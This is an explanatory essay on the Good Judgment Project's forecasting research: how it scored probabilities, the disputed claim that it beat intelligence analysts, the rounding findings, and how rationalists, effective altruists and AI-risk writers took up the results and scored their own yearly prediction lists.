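# How superforecasting research influenced forecasting among effective altruists and people concerned about AI risk

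## What the Good Judgment Project measured

Superforecasting is the practice of putting numerical probabilities on future events, scoring them once the outcomes are known, and giving most weight to the people who score best. The word comes from the Good Judgment Project (GJP), a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock's popular book about the work, *Superforecasting*, was published in 2015.

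Three overlapping groups took a particular interest in the Good Judgment Project (GJP). The rationalist community grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex (later Astral Codex Ten), whose writers draw on cognitive psychology and probability theory to try to reason better. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to do the most good per unit of money or time, and it has its own funders, organisations and online forum. The AI-risk community consists of researchers, writers and funders who work on the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. People in all three groups already liked to state their beliefs as probabilities. They took GJP's results as support for this habit, paid for more research and new forecasting platforms, and gave probabilities for questions about AI decades ahead. How much the results support such long-range AI forecasts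 depends on what the team measured and whom it studied.

### The tournament

In the late 1980s, Tetlock asked professionals to estimate the chances of events up to five years off, such as a peaceful end to apartheid or a coup against Gorbachev. The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even chance (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*). In 2011, the National Academy of Sciences called for systematic records of how accurate intelligence analysts' probability estimates were. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, responded with a forecasting contest between five university-based groups. Each group recruited its own forecasters and devised its own way of combining their answers.

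IARPA, not the researchers, chose the questions. It asked whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012, whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt by a certain day, and whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012. Every question had a deadline and a rule for settling it. For example, a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 flu in China meant at least 20 infected people and five casualties. In the first two years, 199 questions closed. They stayed open for 102 days on average, with a range of 2 to 418 days, according to Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. Over all four years, the contest included hundreds of questions and, according to Tetlock's slides, *How much better can we get*, more than a million forecasts.

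Kokotajlo (2019), in a review for the research group AI Impacts titled *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, adds that most questions concerned events between a month and a year away, and that IARPA picked them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. His source for that range is a conversation with one superforecaster, so it may be a rule of thumb and not a written rule. The range makes sense for a contest, because questions with obvious answers don't distinguish better forecasters from worse ones.

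GJP recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Of those who met the requirements, 83% were men, 76% were US citizens and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training. They scored about as well as MIT students on a short test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. GJP paid participants $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy, and posted the top scores on a public leaderboard. All of the project's findings about good and bad forecasters therefore come from comparing educated people who enjoyed this kind of task.

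### How to score a probability

The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast for each possible outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not). A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that then happens scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If the event doesn't happen, she scores 1.62. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. GJP averaged the scores over the days a question stayed open, and then over questions.

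Suppose someone gives 80% to the likelier answer on a hundred yes-or-no questions and turns out to be right on eighty of them. Eighty forecasts score 0.08 and twenty score 1.28, for an average of 0.32. Kokotajlo, whose example this is, places that score roughly in the middle of the tournament's field. Answering 50% every time would earn 0.50 on yes-or-no questions, and an even spread over GJP's mixture of questions, some with three or more answers, would earn 0.53. The 743 volunteers whom Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied over two years averaged 0.30. A person who was 93% confident and right 93% of the time would score about 0.13, close to the very best. (Many writers halve the scale so that it runs from 0 to 1. On that version the 80% forecaster scores 0.16.)

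The Brier score suits a contest because nobody can expect to gain by reporting a probability she doesn't believe. If she believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*, her expected score on a yes-or-no question is 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(*q* − *p*)². Her report affects only the second term, a penalty that is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper".

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated person gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. Calibration is easy to achieve, and calibrated forecasts can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. She lacks resolution, the ability to give high probabilities on days when it rains and low ones when it doesn't.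 The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus a term for how variable the events are, which the forecaster can't control.

GJP's volunteers were well calibrated, with some overconfidence at every level. Their calibration was worst when they said 100%. Such forecasts were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth, because people did not go back and revise them. Superforecasters were better calibrated than the others, but much of their lead came from better resolution, meaning that they separated events that would happen from those that wouldn't by giving them more distinct probabilities.

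A third measure, the log score, is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident errors. A forecaster who gives 1% to something that happens gets a Brier score of 1.960 and a log score of −4.6. At 0.1%, the Brier score is only slightly worse, at 1.996, but the log score falls to −6.9. At 0%, the log score's penalty is infinite. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues recomputed their results with the log score, and all the main effects held.

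### Who did well, and what helped

After the first year GJP took its 60 best performers, the top 2%, and put them in five teams of twelve. It called them superforecasters. (The word has since become a professional credential too, and a trademark of Good Judgment, the company that carries on the project's approach.) The other volunteers worked alone or in ordinary teams, with or without training, as a random draw decided. For questions open at least a month, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues give these average Brier scores in the second year, by when people made the forecast:

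| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

As a group, the first year's winners did not slide back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if they had merely been lucky. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports the same result a year later. About 70% of individual superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, according to figures from Tetlock's book that Kokotajlo cites. Among all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65, which is high for a field in which sceptics had expected mostly luck. After the first 25 questions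 closed, GJP identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters so far, and a gap of about half a standard deviation between the two groups lasted through the remaining 174 questions.

There are two reasons not to read too much into the label. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Superforecasting* made the simpler point in 2016: two percent of forecasters will always be in the top two percent, and nothing in the data suggests a natural break between them and the person just below the line. The other is that GJP put all its top performers into elite teams. It kept no comparison group of equally good people working alone, so nobody can say how much of the second-year score came from the people and how much from the company they kept. They also worked far harder, at 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in regular teams. (Their fine-grained numbers carried information as well, since rounding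 them off cost accuracy.)

The evidence on training and teamwork is cleaner because volunteers were assigned to them at random. The training took 45 minutes to an hour and taught people to start from a reference class (a set of similar past cases whose frequency serves as a first estimate), average several estimates, and watch for common errors such as overconfidence. Trained volunteers had Brier scores 6 to 11% lower than untrained ones, and the benefit appeared in all four years. Teamwork helped more, with teams 23% more accurate than individuals by Tetlock's figures. Team members shared news articles and debated each other's reasons, and those who commented more tended to forecast better. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.23 with scores on a test of abstract reasoning, 0.30 with working in a team, and 0.17 with having had the training.

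The last gain came from how GJP combined individual forecasts before sending them to IARPA. Its algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the result towards 0 or 1, which is called extremizing. The reasoning is that if several people reach 70% from partly different information, someone with all of that information would often be surer than 70%. Tetlock and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, report that the best algorithms were on the right side of 50/50 for 86.2% of daily forecasts. According to the book, GJP beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* says that IARPA then stopped funding the other university groups. One expert told Kokotajlo that extremizing's success in the tournament now looked like a fluke, and Kokotajlo himself expects it to bring small gains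 most of the time and an occasional large loss.

### The claim about intelligence analysts

The project's most widely repeated result is also its least well supported. In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius, citing a participant in the project, wrote that the top forecasters had beaten the average analyst by "about 30 percent", even though the analysts could see intercepted messages and other secrets. Slate Star Codex reported this as superforecasters beating professional CIA analysts. Tetlock made a narrower claim in a seminar that Kokotajlo quotes, saying that the project had beaten a prediction market inside the intelligence community by 25 or 30 percent.

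The only known data comparing GJP with intelligence analysts come from an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA programme manager, and colleagues, which circulated from 2015. It compared their forecasts on 139 questions between the autumn of 2013 and the early summer of 2014. Analysts with security clearances traded contracts on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, and the price served as the group's probability. GJP's forecasts came from "All Surveys Logit", the most accurate of its some twenty methods, which took the latest forecasts of selected volunteers, weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and psychological profile, and extremized the result. GJP scored 0.15 and the analysts 0.23, a difference of 34.7%.

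In 2022, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research consultancy Arb reviewed the studies comparing forecasters with experts, on a grant from EA's largest funder. Their paper, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, disputes the 30% claim. Goldstein's team had compared GJP volunteers' forecasts, pooled by a sophisticated algorithm, with the analysts' thinly traded market. Leech and Yagudin are 85% confident that the aggregation technique explains part of the gap. When Goldstein's team compared the two groups' markets, the volunteers did about as well as the analysts, and the plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

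The second ground emerged in the comments and also corrected the reviewers, who had first written that superforecasters outperformed the intelligence community. A commenter, Tim Oliver, pointed out that All Surveys Logit drew on thousands of regular forecasters along with a few dozen superforecasters. Yagudin replied by citing a 2017 paper in which Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues had described Goldstein's finding as a win for superforecasters. He then asked the company, which confirmed that Goldstein had no superforecaster-only pool, and the post now says "the Good Judgment Project's best-performing aggregation method".

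Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives of Good Judgment, followed with a post admitting that imprecise language on the company's website had added to the confusion. They said that there are no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst. Instead, they offered an indirect argument based on a superforecaster-only market that GJP ran in the fourth year. It did about as well as All Surveys Logit, which had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7% in the third year. This comparison is suggestive, but it combines two years with different questions, and it still doesn't show how the analysts would have done with GJP's algorithm. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler also could not say where Ignatius got his figure. When his column appeared, fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed.

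The remaining flaws could bias the comparison in either direction. Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a white paper on forecasting in government, commented on Leech and Yagudin's post that analysts specialise, so the market may have had an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the rouble. That would make the analysts look worse than they are. Mandel (2019) notes in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* that the traders were a small, self-selected part of the analytic workforce, perhaps the part that likes forecasting and is good at it, which would make analysts as a whole look better than they are.

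It is still true that a large crowd of volunteers without access to secrets, whose forecasts were pooled well, beat a thinly traded market of analysts who had that access. This is a striking result and gives an agency a reason to change how it pools opinions, but it does not establish that good generalists predict better than specialists. Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies on that wider question. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. The only one to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, also unpublished, gave the forecasters an edge of about 3%. People still repeat the popular version despite the correction. Longterm Wiki, for example, summarises Good Judgment's track-record page as showing that superforecasters beat CIA analysts with classified information by roughly 30%.

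### Where the evidence stops

Forecasting skill looks general across the kinds of questions the tournament asked. Mellers, Stone and colleagues sorted the questions by region, format and length, and people who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others. Kokotajlo builds on this to argue for imitating good forecasters' practices. He grants that the research doesn't directly show how predictable AI is, but he thinks the practices look like general truth-finding skills. This is a reasonable bet, though the AI questions he has in mind are unlike any that GJP scored.

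The clearest difference is how far ahead the forecasts look. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead, so skill did extend the range of forecasting, but by months. Tetlock writes in *Superforecasting* that there is no evidence anyone can make geopolitical or economic forecasts ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", and that in his earlier research the experts' accuracy fell towards chance by five years out. Some long-term trends may be easier to forecast. A superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed guessed that the falling price of computing hardware is fairly easy to predict and the appearance of new technologies very hard.

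Long-range questions also remove the frequent feedback that may have made the volunteers good forecasters, since someone who forecasts the year 2050 will not learn the result in time to improve. GJP recalculated the volunteers' scores every time a question closed. Over the two years, the correlation between the abstract-reasoning test and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first fifty questions to 0.10 on the last fifty, which is consistent with practice making up for some of the difference in ability.

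Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues argue in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that every event is unique in some way and that everything depends on the choice of reference class, in response to the long-standing doubt that one can put a probability on a unique event. GJP's record supports them, since its volunteers did well on many one-off questions. But elections, downgrades and leaders losing office have many close precedents. Searching for comparison cases was the only principle in the training whose use was associated with greater accuracy, and Kokotajlo suspects that questions with a good comparison class may simply be easier. When a technology has no agreed precedent, two people can follow the same advice, choose different classes and reach very different forecasts.

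Even with a good precedent, one question is not enough to judge a forecast. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. GJP's best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimate as quiet weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than untrained people working alone. The 20% estimate may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the one-in-five event happened, and it would take many similar questions to tell which.

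Measuring accuracy at very small probabilities takes more questions than anybody has. By the formula above, a forecaster who says 0.1% when the true chance is 1% loses, on average, 0.00016 of a Brier point per question, while the superforecasters' lead over trained regular teams was around 0.1. GJP checked calibration in bins about five percentage points wide, too coarse to tell 1% from 0.1%, and if IARPA did keep to questions between 10% and 90%, few of them had probabilities that low. Even in a tournament of 199 questions, all about events with a 1% chance, only about two of the events would be expected to happen. The tournament therefore had no way to score the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% forecast of, say, human extinction from AI.

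## Rationalist bloggers and the reception of the book Superforecasting

Rationalists were putting numbers on uncertain claims long before the Good Judgment Project (GJP) had any results. When *Superforecasting* came out, they had been arguing for the habit for twenty-odd years with almost no evidence that it made anyone more accurate.

### Betting on ideas

The oldest of these arguments comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who later started the blog Overcoming Bias. On his web page *Idea Futures* (1996), he dates the idea to the autumn of 1988. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), he complained that academic institutions reward scientists for being popular rather than right, and proposed a betting market on disputed questions. Traders would buy and sell contracts that pay a dollar if a claim turns out to be true. A price of 30 cents would mean that the traders as a group think the claim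 is roughly 30% likely, and anyone who knows better could profit by buying or selling. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling on Science* (2005) quotes an early passage in which Hanson imagines academics having to "put up or shut up", with at least a token bet behind each claim and someone keeping statistics on how well they do, the kind of track record GJP would keep some twenty years later.

Hanson wanted to use the market on questions much harder than IARPA's. He described the scheme again in *Idea futures* (1992), written for *Extropy*, a magazine about life extension, artificial intelligence and space habitation. The article opens by asking whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) is technically feasible. Questions like that may take decades to settle, so people who bet on them get very little feedback.

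Eliezer Yudkowsky, who blogged alongside Hanson on Overcoming Bias from 2006 and founded LessWrong in 2009, was concerned instead with what gives a belief content. His essay *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* begins with two people arguing over whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. One means vibrations in the air and the other means something heard, and they would expect to see the same things if they walked into the forest together. Yudkowsky's advice is "don't ask what to believe—ask what to anticipate". A later LessWrong rerun, which dates the essay to 28 July 2007, gives a simpler example in its summary. Someone who believes that gravity is 9.8 m/s² can work out where the second hand of her watch will be when she hears a bowling ball land. GJP could have scored such a belief if it came with a deadline and a probability. But the essay has no data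 on whether people who follow Yudkowsky's advice make better predictions.

Some rationalists started tracking the accuracy of their predictions. PredictionBook, a free website run by the company that maintained LessWrong, let people record a prediction, a due date and a percentage. Few did so regularly. In one month, only four visitors, including the site's volunteer moderator, came back more than ten times. At the time, LessWrong had about 140,000 visitors a month. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which has run workshops since 2012, taught calibration exercises, and LessWrong's reader surveys asked people how sure they were of their answer to a factual question. Such exercises can teach someone that she is right only 70% of the time when she says she is 90% sure. But they use questions whose answers are already known, so they don't show whether she can forecast.

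When GJP began recruiting in 2011, a LessWrong member posted the call for volunteers under the title *Get paid to train your rationality* and remarked that the pitch could hardly sound more like LessWrong. Several readers signed up. One of them copied his tournament forecasts into PredictionBook so that they wouldn't be available only on GJP's site. Another posted his results from a general-knowledge test that was part of the training. He got 63% of the items right, but his average confidence was 74%, and it was almost the same when he was right (75%) as when he was wrong (73%). One person's score on one quiz proves little, but it is an example of feedback that years of essays hadn't supplied.

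### Scott Alexander's review

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who was already scoring his own yearly predictions on Slate Star Codex, reviewed *Superforecasting* there in February 2016. Most of the review is an admiring summary. Alexander explains that good forecasters start from how often similar things have happened, adjust for the case in front of them, break a question into parts, argue against their own first answer and revise in small steps. He then says these methods are "pretty much the same stuff" as the LessWrong essays and a lot of CFAR's work, because both draw on the same tradition of cognitive science.

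He therefore thinks people who already know the tradition won't learn much from the book, but that it is great for anyone who needs "a high-status and official-looking book" to justify the tradition. He looks forward to quoting Tetlock the next time someone from "a terrible forum" calls everything the rationalists do stupid.

His readers disagreed about this line. One took it as a sneer, implying that only lesser nerds needed status. Another replied that Alexander had meant people who already think this way and want something presentable to hand to others. A third said he had felt the same about *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. Someone else disagreed, saying that Bostrom had compiled arguments that readers couldn't find together anywhere else. So many people asked Alexander whether he was being too dismissive that he added a note.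 He wrote that GJP's existence is important as evidence that the techniques work, but that a reader who knows the techniques could get that evidence more quickly from a study or a news article.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues don't really dispute Alexander's other complaint, that the top 2% is only a cut-off. Their paper *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created", and lists stimulating surroundings and motivation among the causes alongside ability. Superforecasters are not a natural kind, since the researchers partly created them by putting people in good teams.

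One result might count against Alexander. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, whose study of rounding comes up below, estimated how finely each forecaster could usefully divide the probability scale. Superforecasters could make about six more divisions than other volunteers, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, training, teamwork and the number of questions answered. This could reflect a real jump in ability at the top. It could also reflect the effect of working with other superforecasters, or a relationship between accuracy and fineness that curves upwards where the statistical model assumes a straight line. I would not conclude from this result that superforecasters are a distinct kind of forecaster, and Friedman and colleagues do not either.

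### What the tournament added

Alexander's explanation of the resemblance, a common ancestor, fits the dates. Tetlock was running forecasting contests among experts from 1987, a year before Hanson had his idea and two decades before Yudkowsky's essay, so he can't have got the approach from the rationalists. GJP's training came directly from the psychology of judgment. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, describe it as a "cognitive-debiasing" module and start from heuristics and biases, the research programme on systematic errors in intuitive judgment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began. The LessWrong essays drew on the same research. Hanson's markets came from economics instead, and he competed with GJP by helping to lead DAGGRE, another of IARPA's five teams, which pooled its forecasts with a prediction market.

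Rationalists and GJP drew on the same earlier ideas, which weakens the claim that one independently confirmed the other, because they could agree even if those ideas were wrong. GJP's randomised trial of its training is good evidence for the techniques it taught, and no essay on LessWrong had comparable evidence behind it. However, the trial tested an hour of instruction written by Tetlock's team. Nobody randomly assigned volunteers to read Yudkowsky or attend a CFAR workshop, and the rationalists who joined GJP were volunteers like everyone else.

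Some of what rationalists valued most ranked fairly low in Kokotajlo's summary for AI Impacts, which lists fifteen things associated with successful forecasting in rough order of importance and confidence. Past performance is first, precise probabilities are eleventh, the outside view is twelfth and Bayesian reasoning is fourteenth. The passage that Alexander planned to quote to critics is about Tim Minto, a leading superforecaster who knew Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence) but never used it in hundreds of updated forecasts. Tetlock concludes from Minto's example that what matters is the theorem's core idea of updating gradually in proportion to the evidence, though a critic could just as well conclude that forecasters can do without the theorem.

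Hanson's proposal had the most direct test. According to *Superforecasting*, prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30%. Alexander argued in *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"* that a large market with plenty of money in it would close this gap by itself, because Tetlock's superforecasters would trade on it, get rich and make its prices as good as their own forecasts. That's a fair defence of Hanson, since GJP's markets used play money and had few traders, but nobody had run the kind of market Alexander described.

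In the fourth year GJP made the comparison more even by putting 130 superforecasters into ten teams and another 130 into a market, as Minto explained in the comments on a post by the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib. The teams won, though Minto thought three questions with fuzzy outcomes might account for the whole difference. Another participant checked the score sheet and found the teams ahead on 111 questions and behind on 24. A third commenter objected that GJP had adjusted the teams' forecasts statistically but not the market's prices.

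The tournament confirmed a limited set of practices on short-range questions. People also used the book's prestige to support claims the tournament hadn't tested. Alexander said openly that he valued the book partly for its status. Showing a sceptic a respectable study is reasonable if the study covers the point at issue, but "everything we're doing" includes more than the tournament tested. Alexander's summary also slightly overstates the tournament's scope. He illustrates what GJP asked of its forecasters with a 15% chance of a war between the two Koreas "in the next ten years", but no GJP question covered a period nearly that long. Though the example is casual and he builds no argument on the date, a reader who knew the project only from his review would think it had scored forecasts a decade out.

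### The rounding result

One finding in *Superforecasting* changed noticeably as people passed it on. Tetlock writes that in Barbara Mellers's analysis, forecasters who used only tens (20%, 30%) were less accurate than those who used fives, who were less accurate than those who used single percentage points. He also reports that when she rounded everyone's forecasts and scored them again, superforecasters lost accuracy even when she rounded to the nearest 5 points, while regular forecasters lost little even when she rounded to the nearest 20.

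Caplan quoted this on Econlib in October 2015. In his review, Alexander put it more loosely and vividly: superforecasters say things like "82% chance", rounding "to the nearest 5 (or 10, or whatever)" hurt them significantly, and "that 2% is actually doing good work." His commenters didn't believe it. When he posted the original passage in his list of highlights, he admitted he had trouble believing it too. The blogger Jason Collins, in *Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, called it the most surprising finding in the book and told his readers that a superforecaster will distinguish between 63% and 65%. In July 2019 Kokotajlo wrote that superforecasters "really were making use of all 101 numbers from 0.00 to 1.00".

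Mellers and colleagues reported a more modest result than the book in a journal article published the same year. They rounded forecasts to the nearest 5, 10 and 33 percentage points. Superforecasters' accuracy fell significantly with rounding to 10, and everyone else's only with rounding to 33. They found no significant loss from rounding to 5. Alexander's offhand "or 10, or whatever" was therefore closer to the evidence than the sentence in the book that he was paraphrasing. Kokotajlo later added a note to his post saying that he had been told the figure should be 0.1 rather than 0.05, but he left the line about all 101 numbers above it.

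His footnote for that line cites a different paper, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, including Mellers and Tetlock. The group had circulated a draft in July 2015, seven months before Alexander's review. They took 888,328 GJP forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins, moved each forecast to the middle of its bin and measured how much worse the Brier score became. They chose the number of bins to match the way intelligence agencies write: two for "we judge that" (likely or not), three for low, moderate and high confidence, and seven for the official vocabulary running from "remote" to "almost certain".

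| Forecasts rounded into | All forecasters, median loss | Superforecasters, median loss | Superforecasters, mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bins | 22.1% | 141.7% | 562.0% |
| Three bins | 7.3% | 54.7% | 236.1% |
| Seven equal bins | 1.2% | 10.2% | 40.4% |
| Seven bins, official 2015 definitions | 0.9% | 1.7% | 6.1% |

The percentages in the last column are so large partly because they come from dividing by very small numbers. Friedman and colleagues use the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1. A forecast of 98% on something that happens scores 0.0004. Rounded to 75%, the middle of the upper of two bins, it scores 0.0625, which is more than 150 times as bad, but the difference is only about 0.06 points. The medians are a better guide, and judged by them, the paper's case is strong against "we judge that" and weaker against the seven official phrases.

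Most of the superforecasters' loss from rounding came at the two ends of the scale. With seven equal bins, their median loss was 32% on forecasts below 14% or above 86%, and 1% on forecasts near 50%. The official vocabulary does much better than seven equal bins because its outermost categories are only about five percentage points wide. Friedman and colleagues correctly point out that superforecasters lost something in every part of the range, but a superforecaster who gave exact numbers only at the extremes and used broad categories elsewhere would lose very little.

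Friedman and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary volunteers. Moving their most confident forecasts towards the middle made the forecasts slightly better at the median, by 0.5% on the Brier score and 7.5% on the log score. People who give forecasts near 0% or 100% tend to be overconfident, and rounding offsets some of that. A blogger who says 1% may be more like these volunteers than like a superforecaster, and nobody can tell without a track record.

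Friedman and colleagues estimated how many bins a person could use by adding bins until rounding no longer detectably harmed accuracy. The average superforecaster reached 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide, with a standard deviation of 5.6 bins. Even someone one standard deviation above that average would have about 17 bins, each roughly six points wide, far fewer than the 101 whole-number percentages from 0 to 100.

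The last digit can still carry information. Rounding an informative forecast should on average lose some of it, and nobody thinks in a fixed number of probability levels that grows as she improves. But the loss is small. On the 0-to-1 scale, a well-calibrated forecaster who says 80% when she believes 82% adds 0.0004 to her expected score, compared with the superforecasters' average score of 0.093. Rounding every forecast to the nearest five points adds about 0.0002 on average, a fifth of one percent of that score. Alexander's 2% may well carry some information, but 380 questions are far too few to detect it.

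People can also easily fake precision. When Caplan quoted the passage, he called it a deep finding that "could easily reverse if widely known", and one of his readers predicted that everyone selling made-up forecasts would start quoting three decimal places to sound credible. Friedman and colleagues found that how often a volunteer used numbers other than multiples of ten didn't help to predict how finely that person could usefully divide the scale, once they had controlled for accuracy, effort, training and teamwork. The factors that did help were accuracy, the number of questions answered (partly because more answers make small losses easier to detect), the hour of training and working in a team. Numeracy, education and the tests of thinking style added nothing. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't cover distant events, since the average forecast in their data came 76 days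 before its question closed.

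## Annual prediction lists that bloggers score themselves

A blogger who wants readers to take his percentages seriously can publish a list of predictions in January and grade it a year later. LessWrong readers were doing this before GJP recruited its first volunteers. The site's *New Year's Predictions Thread* for 2010 invited forecasts for the coming year and decade, "when practical with probabilities attached". In *So... how did I do for my 2011 predictions?*, one reader graded his own list. He had given 5% to the publication of the fifth *Song of Ice and Fire* novel, which came out, and 67% to his 96-year-old grandmother surviving the year, but she died in January. He had also given the Large Hadron Collider less than one chance in a million of destroying the world. It didn't, but a single year's result can't show whether that estimate was better than one in a thousand.

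Not everyone wanted to give exact probabilities. In the *New Year's Prediction Thread (2014)*, a developer who lived on bitcoin donations predicted that bitcoin's price would pass $5,000 because of new exchange-traded funds. When readers asked for a probability, he answered "better than even odds" and said that anything more precise would be dishonest. Others told him that naming a cause made the prediction harder to judge, since nobody could say afterwards why the price had moved.

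### Scott Alexander's lists

Alexander scored a list for every year from 2014 to 2021. He started two years before he reviewed *Superforecasting*, so he didn't get the idea from the book. His 2021 list, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2021), had 108 short items, each with a percentage. Unless he said otherwise, each was about what would be true on 1 January 2022. He gave an 80% chance that Joe Biden's approval rating would be above 50%, 60% that SpaceX's Starship would reach orbit, 40% that bitcoin would be above $100,000 and 90% that he would have read and reviewed *How Asia Works*. He tried not to do any research or look at prediction markets, because he was testing how well he could judge his own certainty, not how much he knew. He published the list in April, when a third of the year was already over.

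To grade a list, Alexander restates every prediction below 50% as its opposite, so a 20% chance that Google would allow remote work becomes an 80% chance that it wouldn't. To check his calibration, he groups predictions with the same percentage and counts how many came true. The table below shows results for three of the years, with combined totals in the last column, and leaves out the few predictions above 90%. The 2016 figures come from a reader who copied them into the comments on Econlib, and the others come from Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions* and *Grading My 2021 Predictions* (2022).

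| Stated probability | 2016 | 2020 | 2021 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 13 | 17 of 35 (49%) |
| 60% | 12 of 21 | 8 of 16 | 11 of 22 | 31 of 59 (53%) |
| 70% | 13 of 16 | 15 of 21 | 20 of 26 | 48 of 63 (76%) |
| 80% | 13 of 16 | 14 of 22 | 20 of 23 | 47 of 61 (77%) |
| 90% | 16 of 17 | 16 of 19 | 10 of 11 | 42 of 47 (89%) |

The top row means almost nothing, because "Trump is re-elected: 50%" counts as a miss in 2020, but Alexander could equally have written "Trump is not re-elected: 50%" and had a hit. His readers argue about this every year. He conceded the point in his 2019 results, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020) carried, but kept the 50% items because he was undecided about some things.

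Alexander thought he had been overconfident in 2020 and very slightly underconfident in 2021. He traced most of the 2020 misses to expecting COVID lockdowns to end much sooner than they did and to not foreseeing his dispute with the *New York Times* and its consequences. At first he refused to treat this as an excuse, since a calibrated forecaster should allow for surprises, but he then partly changed his mind. He reasoned that most years are normal, a few are strange, and nobody knows in advance which are which, so someone who is calibrated over the long run should look a little underconfident in normal years and badly overconfident in strange ones. He had been about 4% underconfident in 2019 and 10% overconfident in 2020. The argument is sound, but it also means that one bad year can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated.

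### What twenty predictions can show

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can look overconfident on a short list by chance. Suppose a blogger makes 20 predictions at 90% and 17 come true. That is 85%, so his graph dips below the line. If each prediction independently has a 90% chance of coming true, the probability of getting all 20 right is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The probability of getting exactly 19 right is 27%, and of exactly 18 it is 29%. That leaves a 32% chance of 17 or fewer, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do this badly or worse on about one list in three. Alexander got 16 out of 19 at 90% in 2020, and a calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse 29% of the time. Even his 14 out of 22 at 80% looks terrible on a graph, but a calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about 6% of the time.

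A short list also misses people who are overconfident. If someone makes 20 predictions at 90% confidence, 15 or fewer must come true for the score to be surprising at the usual 5% threshold. Someone whose 90% predictions actually come true 80% of the time would score that low only 37% of the time. They would get 18 or more right, and so appear well calibrated, 21% of the time.

More predictions make it easier to tell poor calibration from bad luck. If a forecaster got 170 of 200 right, the same 85%, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a calibrated forecaster does that badly less than 2% of the time. Alexander averaged about 16 predictions a year in his 90% bin in the three years above, so he would need more than twelve years to reach 200. Fewer predictions are enough to rule out large errors. If his 90% predictions had only a 70% chance of coming true, he would have had almost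 no chance of getting 42 out of 47 right.

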